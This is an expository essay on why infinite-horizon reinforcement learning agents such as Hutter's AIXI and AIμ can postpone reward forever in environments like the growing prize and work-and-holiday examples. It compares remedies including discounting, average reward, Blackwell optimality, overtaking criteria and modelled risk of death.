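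### Work and holidays

The growing prize is a single reward, but in his 2003 exposition, under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", Hutter describes an environment that can supply reward on almost every day of an endless life. Each day the agent works or rests. Work yields no reward, and rest yields a reward of 1 if the agent has earned the day off and 0 otherwise. An unbroken stretch of n days of work earns the next n² days off. A single stretch of ten days therefore earns 100 days off, while two separate stretches of five days earn 50 in total.

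With a lifetime of m = s + s² days, the best plan is to work for the first s days and rest for the remaining s²:

| Lifetime in days | Days of work | Days of holiday, and total reward | Share of life with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 0.909 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.990 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999 |

The best plan earns a total reward of m + 1/2 − √(m + 1/4). Breaking up the work lowers the total reward. An agent that alternates two days of work with four days of rest earns 72 over 110 days, while the best plan earns 100. Hutter regards the best plans for finite lifetimes as exactly what a designer should want, and these plans get better as the lifetime grows.

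Agents with longer lifetimes also start the holiday later. On day 11, an agent with a lifetime of 110 days is already resting, while an agent with a lifetime of 10,100 days is still working. In general, the agent works on day k if its lifetime is at least k + k² days, so it works on day 1,000 if its lifetime is at least 1,001,000 days. For any given day, work is therefore the best action for every sufficiently long lifetime. The limiting agent works every day and gets a total reward of 0, which Hutter calls "obviously the worst possible behavior".

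Hutter calls this agent "lazy" because it works constantly but never collects its reward.

A finite lifetime removes the problem in theory, but a long enough one makes no practical difference. With the lifetime of 2^(2^16) steps that Hutter suggests, the agent would work for about 10^9864 days before its first holiday. That is the right plan for such a lifetime, but to an observer the agent would behave just like the immortal one.

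In this environment, a moving window helps. An agent that always looks 110 days ahead takes a holiday after 11 days of work, because it has then earned 121 days off. These fill its whole window, so it gains nothing by working longer. With the growing prize, the agent could always gain by waiting, because the far end of its window always held a slightly larger reward.

### Why the limit fails

The limit of a sequence of optimal policies need not be optimal for the limiting problem, and in both of Hutter's examples it is the worst policy of all. The argument for the limiting policy is roughly that the best policy for a lifetime of 100 steps is very good, the best for 1,000 steps is better still, and so on. But it doesn't follow that the policy this sequence approaches is the best one for an unlimited lifetime.

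Write π_m for the policy that collects the growing prize at step m, and V for the total reward a policy earns over an endless life. As m grows, π_m approaches the policy that never collects, and

lim V(π_m) = 1, but V(lim π_m) = 0

As the collection step gets later, the policy approaches "never collect", in the sense that the two agree for longer. For example, "collect at step 1,000" and "never collect" prescribe the same action for the first 999 steps. But their values are 0.999 and 0, and the difference grows if we replace 1,000 with a larger number. All the reward depends on the single action of collecting, which the limiting policy never takes.

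Such a jump is impossible if later rewards get less and less weight and the weights have a finite sum. Two policies that agree for long enough then have nearly the same value, which is the continuity condition from Wyeth and Hutter's theorem. A plain sum of rewards over an unlimited future doesn't meet this condition. With geometric discounting, the jump returns in the limit as γ approaches 1.

The two examples differ in what the agent could have done instead. With the growing prize, an agent that lives forever has no best policy. Whichever step it picks to collect the prize, it would get more by waiting one step longer, so any rule that makes it collect leaves it with a little less than it could have had.

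In the work-and-holiday environment, the agent has good endless plans. It could repeatedly work ten days and rest 100, earning a reward on 10 days out of 11. Or it could work one day and rest one, work two and rest four, work three and rest nine, and so on. After ten rounds it would have rested on 385 of 440 days, and after 100 rounds on 98.5 per cent of all days. This share keeps rising towards 1, which no plan can beat in the long run. The limit excludes all these plans because, for every long finite lifetime, one long stretch of work followed by one long holiday is better.

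### An agent that is always defined

Hutter knew that the simple limit might not exist. Suppose one opening action leads to a reward of 0.5 at step 1 and then 1 at every even step, while another leads to 1 at every odd step. All other rewards are 0. The first action's total reward is 0.5 higher than the second's when the lifetime is even and 0.5 lower when it is odd, so the best opening action keeps switching as the lifetime grows.

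He got around this with a construction that always yields an action, as long as there are finitely many to choose from. At each step, given the history so far, Hutter's infinite-horizon agent does the following:

1. Find the best action for each possible lifetime.
2. Keep every action that is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes, meaning that for any number M it is still the best action for some lifetime above M.
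3. Take any action that remains, such as the first in a fixed order.

Step 2 always leaves at least one action, because there are infinitely many lifetimes but only finitely many actions, so at least one action must recur infinitely often. In the example with odd and even steps, both opening actions remain and the agent may take either. The construction doesn't need the total reward to converge. When the simple limit exists, the agent takes that action.

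This would have made AIXI independent of any choice of horizon, and Hutter found it mathematically elegant, but he then showed with the work-and-holiday example that it fails. On day k, work is the best action for every lifetime of k + k² or more, so it is the only action left after step 2. In the growing-prize environment, waiting is always the only action left. Changing how step 3 chooses can't help, because there is only one action to choose from.

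Under this construction, the agent evaluates each action separately and never calculates the total reward its actions will produce together. Waiting at step 100 is right if the agent will collect at step 1,000, and waiting at step 1,000 is right if it will collect at step 10,000. Each action is part of an excellent plan, but the plan is different each time, and the agent never carries one out.

The agent can wait even when waiting gains nothing. If a prize is worth 1 whenever the agent collects it, then at step k, collecting now and waiting are equally good for every lifetime longer than k. Hutter's formula breaks ties by taking whichever of the best actions comes first in a fixed order. If "wait" comes before "collect" in that order, the agent waits at every step and never receives the prize.

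### AIμ fails too

The agent in these examples is AIμ, so it already knows how much holiday each day of work will earn. More data, a better prior or more exploration would therefore make no difference.

Hutter took some comfort from this, because it means the failure isn't specific to the mixture. In the first version of the argument, from April 2000, Hutter added that no system can be better than AIμ, which is true for a fixed lifetime but not for an infinite horizon. An agent that repeats ten days of work and 100 days of rest earns more than AIμ does with an infinite horizon. AIμ therefore no longer serves as a benchmark, because a mixture agent that learned to match it perfectly would also earn nothing.

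Whether AIXI would do so is less certain. Hutter expected it to try both actions for a while, learn how holidays work, and then behave like AIμ, because the simplest programs that fit the evidence come to dominate the mixture. In 2000 he wrote that AIXI fails as AIμ does, but by 2003 he had changed this to "(probably) fails", and he offered no proof.

The caution is reasonable, because an agent without a horizon can be very sensitive to small doubts. Suppose a mixture agent gives a weight of 0.9 to the true holiday rule and 0.1 to a rival that is identical, except that working for more than 100 days in a row ends all reward forever. If the agent alternates 100 days of work with 10,000 days of rest, it earns 0.990 per day under both rules. If it works for longer than 100 days in a row, it can expect at most 0.9 per day over a long life, since it earns at most 1 per day under the true rule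 and nothing more under the rival. So it never works for more than 100 days in a row, however long its lifetime, and its mistaken doubt about the rule makes it do better than AIμ.

AIXI's list contains many such rivals, as well as environments that punish the agent for resting too early. The programming language determines which of them weigh more, so it is hard to say what an immortal AIXI would do.

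Hutter still hoped that an unlimited horizon would be harmless in most environments that matter. If the environment consists of independent episodes, such as a series of separate games, looking ahead past a certain point makes no difference. In the work-and-holiday environment, by contrast, what the agent does on one day can affect its reward millions of days later. Hutter conjectured that letting the horizon grow without limit leads to correct behaviour in "weakly separable" environments, which loosely means those where distant times don't depend on each other too much.

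One precise condition he considered was that the environment be "farsighted", which he defined in 2000 as meaning that the best action settles down as the lifetime grows. He gave the environment with work and holidays as an example that lacks this property, but the best action there does settle down, on work. An environment can therefore meet the definition and still lead the agent to the worst possible result. A useful condition would have to concern the reward the agent ends up with as well as the stability of its actions.

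### Wine that keeps improving

Philosophers and economists have run into similar problems without any theory of learning agents. One is a puzzle from a 1983 paper in *Noûs* by the philosopher John Pollock, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Ordinary wine improves for some years and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. The puzzle is when we should drink it.

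The wine poses the same problem as the growing prize. Every date is worse than the next, so there is no best date, and an instruction to drink the wine on the best date can't be followed. That doesn't mean we should never drink it, which would be worse than drinking it on any date. A person who sees this can open the bottle on some arbitrary evening. Hutter's infinite-horizon agent can't, because its rule determines its action every evening, and that action is always to wait.

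### Savings that nobody spends

The economist Tjalling Koopmans encountered the problem of endless postponement in a model of how much a society should save, which he presented in the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965). In the model, people can consume what they produce or invest it to produce more later. Koopmans found that if they care about average welfare per person, a best plan exists even when they don't discount the future at all, but not when the discount rate is negative.

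The result changes if the population keeps growing and the planner gives weight to its size. A society that makes a sacrifice at the start can always increase total welfare by waiting longer to enjoy the proceeds, because more people will then share them. If the population grows by one per cent a year, a feast that benefits everyone alive equally does twice as much good when held 70 years later. Counting everyone equally then has the same effect as discounting welfare per person at a rate of about minus one per cent, which is below Koopmans's limit of zero.

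Here the benefit of waiting grows with time, whereas in Hutter's first example it shrinks, and the agent's total possible gain after step 100 is less than 0.01. The result for average welfare also shows that a lack of discounting isn't enough to cause endless postponement. The environment must also offer something better for every further delay.

Some people cite this problem as a reason to discount the future. They argue that if we gave the future the same weight as the present, we would invest nearly all our income and never spend it. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, replies that generations who followed this principle of equal weight, or merely tried to, could never end up saving forever. He thinks the real difficulty is that we cannot foresee the end of the world.

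Rendall has a point, at least for a society that compares complete plans by their total welfare. Saving forever would produce far less welfare than saving for a century and then spending, so the principle rules out endless saving even though it can't be used to pick the best year to stop. This argument doesn't work for Hutter's agent, because the agent only compares plans for finite lifetimes, and in each of those comparisons the plan that waits longer does end with the reward.

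### The button that everyone leaves to the next agent

The procrastination paradox of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein involves no growing reward. An agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or leave it to a successor, which may be a machine it has built or the agent itself at the next step. Each agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action will lead to the button being pressed.

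Suppose that each agent fully trusts its successor's proofs. The first agent knows that its successor has the same goal and will take only actions it has proved sufficient to achieve that goal. The first agent therefore concludes that its successor will ensure that the button gets pressed, and that it need not press the button itself. Every later agent reasons the same way about its own successor, so nobody presses the button, although every agent has proved that somebody will.

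The mistake is to assume that everything the agent and its successors prove is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove, as a general principle, that everything it proves is true. Agents that assume it anyway can end up proving things that are false.

A deadline would solve the problem, as it does for the growing prize, because the last agent would have no successor and would have to press the button itself. But these agents gain nothing by waiting, and the paradox doesn't involve a limit over longer and longer lifetimes. The closest case among Hutter's agents is the one with the constant prize, which also gains nothing by waiting. That agent waits because of the order in which it lists its actions, and it needs no false belief that it will collect later.

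## What can make an unending agent act now

The agents in the button paradox would act if they had a deadline. An immortal agent has no deadline, so something else has to make waiting worse than acting. The growing prize and the work-and-holiday environment are good tests of any proposed remedy, because an immortal agent gets nothing in either.

### When a best policy exists

The standard remedy is discounting. Lattimore and Hutter prove that every environment has a best policy if there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite sum.

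The proof that a best policy exists starts from the fact that, for any t, there are only finitely many ways to behave during the first t steps. Any infinite list of policies therefore contains a subsequence that agrees with some limiting policy for more and more steps. Such a subsequence exists even when the list is chosen so that its values approach the highest possible value. As noted earlier, when the weights have a finite sum, the values along the subsequence approach the value of the limiting policy, so that policy is a best one.

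In the growing-prize environment, the policies "collect at step m" still approach "never collect" as m grows. But with discounting, their values, γ^m(1 − 1/m), approach 0, the value of never collecting. The value no longer drops from 1 to 0 in the limit, and some finite step is the best time to collect.

The limits on actions and rewards matter. If the agent had infinitely many actions and action n gave a reward of 1 − 1/n, there would be no best action even for a life of one step. If rewards had no upper limit and a prize doubled at every step, an agent with γ = 0.99 would always gain by waiting another step to collect it.

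Lattimore and Hutter's theorem also covers weights with an infinite sum, including no discounting, but only in environments where the most any policy can expect to earn after step t shrinks to 0 as t grows. The growing prize doesn't meet this condition because an agent that has waited until step t can still get almost 1. Shane Legg and Hutter had suggested dropping the discount function and relying on the environment to make late rewards small. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant, but point out that a discount function gives the designer direct control over how short-sighted the agent is.

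### How long a discounting agent waits

At step k, an agent with geometric discounting can have 1 − 1/k now or γ(1 − 1/(k + 1)) after one more step. Collecting is at least as good once

k ≥ 1/√(1 − γ)

In the work-and-holiday environment, suppose first that the agent gets only one stretch of work and one holiday. Working for s days and then resting for s² days is worth

γ^s × (1 − γ^(s²))/(1 − γ)

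Working longer lowers the first factor, because the holiday starts later, and raises the second, because the holiday is longer. If the agent can work again after each holiday, it loses less by taking a short holiday, so the best stretch of work is shorter.

| γ | Step at which the agent collects the prize | Value of the prize | Days of work before a single holiday | Days of work before each of many holidays |
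|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.99 | 249 | 112 |

These agents do well when holidays repeat, with the first resting on 92 per cent of all days and the second on 99 per cent. But every delay in the table grows without bound as γ approaches 1, and the limiting agent again never collects. Hutter warned in 2006 that such a limiting agent can perform very poorly, so the designer has to fix γ in advance, and he asked how to choose it.

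Under power discounting, the delay instead grows with the agent's age, but the agent always collects eventually. With weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), an agent that faces the growing prize from birth collects it at step 2, for a reward of 0.5. If such a prize first appears when the agent is 1,000 steps old, the agent waits until the prize's 23rd step and gets 0.957. If it first appears when the agent is one million steps old, the agent waits until the 708th step and gets 0.9986.

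### What an average ignores

A designer who dislikes discounting could rank plans by their average reward per step over an endless life. In the work-and-holiday environment, this rules out working forever, which averages 0. The plan from the previous section with ever longer rounds (work 1, 2, 3, … days and rest 1, 4, 9, … days) does as well as possible. After n rounds, the share of days with reward is

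(2n + 1)/(2n + 4)

The average dips during each stretch of work, for example from 0.875 to 0.854 during the eleventh, but the dips become shallower and the average approaches 1.

Hutter objected in 2003 that a finite delay doesn't affect a long-run average. An agent that behaves arbitrarily for the first k steps and optimally from then on may have the same average as one that behaves optimally from the start. An agent could idle for a million days before its first round of work and still average 1.

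Because of this indifference, the agent can again postpone forever. Idling today is consistent with a plan that averages 1, as long as the agent begins tomorrow. An agent that checks each day only whether its next action belongs to some best plan may therefore idle every day, and its average is then 0. To avoid this, it has to choose a whole plan and keep to it.

With the growing prize, averages don't help at all. The agent can receive only one reward, so every plan averages 0, including never collecting.

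Hutter considered breaking such ties with the *differential gain*, which adds up how far each reward lies above or below the long-run average. In the growing-prize environment, where the average is 0, the differential gain is the total reward, so waiting one step longer always increases it. In the work-and-holiday environment, any plan that averages 1 includes infinitely many days of work, each counting as −1, so all these plans tie at minus infinity. Hutter was willing to accept infinite gains but was more concerned that in general environments the sum may keep oscillating and have no limit.

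### When averages and discounts agree

Hutter (2006) compares the long-run average reward with the discounted value of the distant future. To calculate the discounted value, he divides the weighted sum of the rewards from step k onward by the total remaining weight, then lets k go to infinity. He proves that if the average and the discounted value both converge, they converge to the same number. This holds for any sequence of rewards, provided that the discount weights have a finite sum and never increase.

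One of them may settle without the other, depending on how fast the effective horizon grows:

- If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, a settled average implies a settled discounted value.
- If it grows at most in proportion to age, a settled discounted value implies a settled average.

Suppose rewards come in runs: one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average reward settles at 1/2. With geometric discounting, the runs eventually become much longer than the horizon, so the discounted value swings between almost 1 at the start of a run of 1s and almost 0 at the start of a run of 0s. With weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), the horizon covers more and more runs, so the discounted value also settles at 1/2.

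If each run is twice as long as the last, the average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, because the latest run always makes up a large share of the history. With weights of 1/(t ln² t), whose horizon grows faster than the agent's age, the discounted value still settles at 1/2.

Power discounting satisfies both conditions, which is one reason Hutter recommends weights of 1/t². The result implies that an agent with these weights does as well as possible in the long run in the work-and-holiday environment. With the similar weights 1/(t(t + 1)), an agent 10,000 days old could work for 600 days and then rest for 360,000, and the days of rest would carry 92 per cent of its remaining weight. At one million days old, it could raise this share to 98 per cent by choosing a suitable stretch of work, and the share approaches 1 as the agent ages. The optimal agent does at least as well at every age,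 so its discounted value approaches 1, and by Hutter's theorem its average reward does too.

A geometric agent with γ = 0.99 repeats its 11-day stretches forever and averages 0.917. It would never follow the plan with ever longer rounds, because at the start of a 500-day stretch of work, the holiday after it would be worth less than one per cent of the maximum.

### Blackwell optimality

A designer can also look for a policy that stays optimal as γ approaches 1. A policy is called *Blackwell optimal* if it is optimal for every γ between some threshold γ_0 and 1. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy.

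In such an MDP, the agent can restrict itself to policies that always take the same action in the same state. There are finitely many of these, for example 1,024 with ten states and two actions. The value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of any two policies are either equal for all γ or cross only finitely many times. After the last crossing, the same policy remains best as γ approaches 1.

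The growing prize has a different state for every step, so there are infinitely many policies to compare. Collecting at step k + 1 becomes better than collecting at step k when γ rises above 1 − 1/k². This threshold is 0.99 for k = 10 and 0.9999 for k = 100, and it keeps getting closer to 1 as k grows, so no policy stays best as γ approaches 1.

If the prize stops growing at step 100, the MDP becomes finite. The last crossing is then at 1 − 1/99², or about 0.9999, and collecting at step 100 is best for every γ above that. Similarly, if stretches of work longer than 100 days earn no extra holiday, the Blackwell-optimal plan is to alternate 100 days of work with 10,000 days of rest. Unlike an average, Blackwell optimality also penalises pointless delay, because a later reward is worth less for any γ below 1.

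Blackwell optimality can still require very long waits. If the prize grows until step one billion, the agent waits until then. The threshold γ_0 also depends on the environment, so a designer who doesn't know the environment can't tell which γ is high enough.

Blackwell's theorem doesn't cover a Bayesian mixture of finite MDPs either, because the agent's belief can take infinitely many values. The lever example from the start, with a guaranteed payment of 0.55, shows what can go wrong. An agent with γ = 0.99 gives up on the lever once failures outnumber payouts by two, while one with γ = 0.9999 holds out until the difference is four. Their long-run average rewards under the mixture are 0.723 and 0.725. The closer γ is to 1, the longer the agent persists, and the limiting agent never gives up. It earns 0.9 per step in ν1 and 0.1 in ν2, for a mean of 0.5, which is less than the 0.55 it would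 earn by never touching the lever.

Here the immortal agent explores forever instead of waiting for a prize, but for the same reason, because another pull loses a fixed amount of reward, while finding a good lever would bring more reward forever. A good endless policy exists here too. The agent could act on whichever candidate is more likely and also pull the lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It would eventually earn 0.9 per step in ν1 and 0.55 in ν2, for a mean of 0.725.

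### Overtaking and near-optimal plans

Economists in the 1960s faced similar problems in models of endless growth and developed *overtaking criteria*. In one version, plan A is at least as good as plan B if, from some step on, A's total reward so far is never lower than B's. This test can compare plans whose totals are infinite, and it can detect finite delays that don't change the average reward.

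For the growing prize, overtaking rules out never collecting, because every plan that collects after step 1 beats it. But collecting at step 101 beats collecting at step 100, and so on, so there is still no best plan.

The work-and-holiday environment has no best plan either. Merging the first two stretches of work improves the plan with growing rounds. Instead of working one day, resting one, working two and resting four, the agent works three days and rests nine, then continues the old plan four days late. From day 8 onward, the new plan's total reward is never lower than the old one's, and it moves ahead by up to four rewards during every later stretch of work. The same change improves any plan with two or more stretches of work. If the agent keeps merging, the first holiday comes later and later, and the limit is again to work forever.

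Some plans are also impossible to compare. In the earlier example with rewards on even or odd steps, one plan is ahead by 0.5 after every even step and behind by 0.5 after every odd one, so neither permanently overtakes the other.

A designer can instead settle for an ε-optimal policy. In the growing-prize environment, waiting past step k gains at most 1/k, so the agent can collect once 1/k ≤ ε, which is at step 100 for ε = 0.01. In the work-and-holiday environment, alternating 99 days of work with 99² days of rest gives an average of 0.99, which is within 0.01 of the best.

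This works only if the agent stops when the remaining gain is small. Without discounting, waiting loses nothing, so a rule that only requires each action to be within ε of the best would always allow the agent to wait. The designer also has to choose ε, and a smaller ε makes the agent wait longer, just as a higher γ does.

Lattimore and Hutter note that when the weights have an infinite sum, even ε-optimal policies don't exist in some environments. Suppose that the agent can take only one holiday in its life, which lasts n² days if it starts after n days of work, and that each day off earns a reward of 1. Every plan then has a finite total reward, but one more day of work always adds at least three days off. For every plan, some other plan earns over 1 more, so no plan is ε-optimal for ε = 1.

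### Whether expecting to die supplies a horizon

A constant risk of death has the same effect as geometric discounting, so an agent that expects to die might not need a discount function. AIXI seems to have this expectation built in, because its mixture is a semimeasure, which means its probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. The paper proves that, for an agent that maximises value, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where every later reward is 0.

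If a prize is always worth 1, even a tiny risk of dying first breaks the tie between collecting it now and collecting it later, making now strictly better.

However, AIXI's estimate of this risk falls as the agent survives. Martin and colleagues compare the true environment with a safe twin, which makes the same predictions except that the agent never dies. Each time the agent survives a risky step, the true environment loses weight relative to its twin. Only the agent's death could favour the true environment, and the agent can't learn from that. With a risk of one per cent per step, the ratio of the true environment's weight to the twin's falls to 37 per cent of its starting value after 100 steps and to 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

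If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the risk provably approaches 0 along the history it experiences, whatever actions it takes and however risky the environment really is. For risky environments, the proof relies on the particular weights AIXI gives to programs.

Suppose an undiscounted agent faces the growing prize and gives equal weight to a world with a one per cent risk of death per step and an otherwise identical world without that risk. It collects the prize at step 15. If it survives another 1,000 steps and is then offered a new prize, it never collects, because the risky world now has too little weight to offset the gain from waiting. If the world is in fact risky, the agent will live for about 100 more steps on average and die without collecting the new prize.

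The probability AIXI gives to dying may fall more slowly over time than this agent's. AIXI's list contains programs that copy the true environment until some step k and then get stuck. As k grows, the weights of these programs shrink about as slowly as those of the universal discount. That could make an immortal AIXI collect the growing prize eventually, perhaps after an astronomically long wait. The slower decline wouldn't help in the work-and-holiday environment. As long as AIXI gives some probability to living forever, every plan that keeps earning holidays has an infinite expected total, so the totals can't rank these plans.

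AIXI's growing confidence also applies only to the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with one safe action and one that amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never learns whether jumping would kill it. They conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. This makes matters worse for an agent that keeps waiting for a prize, because it becomes ever more certain that waiting is safe but may still suspect that collecting the prize is deadly.

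A designer could keep the estimate from fading by building the same risk of death into every candidate environment, because the agent's survival would then be no evidence about which candidate is true. But this is equivalent to geometric discounting, and the designer would still have to choose the rate. It also requires nonnegative rewards. Martin and colleagues prove that if all rewards are below 0, AIμ takes any action that leads to certain death, because death ends its losses.

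### Hutter's conjecture about separable environments

The remaining option is to leave the agent's horizon unlimited and restrict the environments it faces, as in Hutter's conjecture about weakly separable environments.

The conjecture's exact claim is unclear. In 2003 Hutter listed several separability conditions in rough order of generality and called the more general ones weak, but said he meant the label qualitatively. He counted farsighted environments, where the best action converges as the lifetime grows, as weakly separable. The same paper describes the work-and-holiday environment as farsighted, so if farsighted environments count as weakly separable, his own example refutes the conjecture.

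The conjecture clearly holds for independent episodes of limited length, such as separate games, because the end of each game is a deadline. If the agent can collect a prize only before the game ends, on the last move collecting it is strictly better than waiting.

Another condition on Hutter's list, that the next percept depend only on the last few steps, isn't enough without such deadlines. If there are also finitely many actions and percepts and the rules never change, the environment is a finite MDP, so a Blackwell-optimal policy exists. But Hutter's construction for an infinite horizon can fail to find it. For example, suppose each percept shows whether the prize that is always worth 1 is still there. The next percept then depends only on the last step, and the Blackwell-optimal policy is to collect at once, but Hutter's agent may wait forever because of the tie described earlier. A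 correct version of the conjecture would also need a rule for ties.

Requiring every mistake to be repairable, as the results on Thompson sampling do, wouldn't help. In the work-and-holiday environment, an agent can recover from any amount of wasted time by starting a long enough stretch of work. The agent with an unlimited horizon fails there because it never stops preparing, not because it falls into a trap.

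Hutter's later work on these questions still limits how much the future counts. His 2006 paper recommends quadratic discounting, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) still defines AIXI with a finite lifetime, which the designer can set to any large number.
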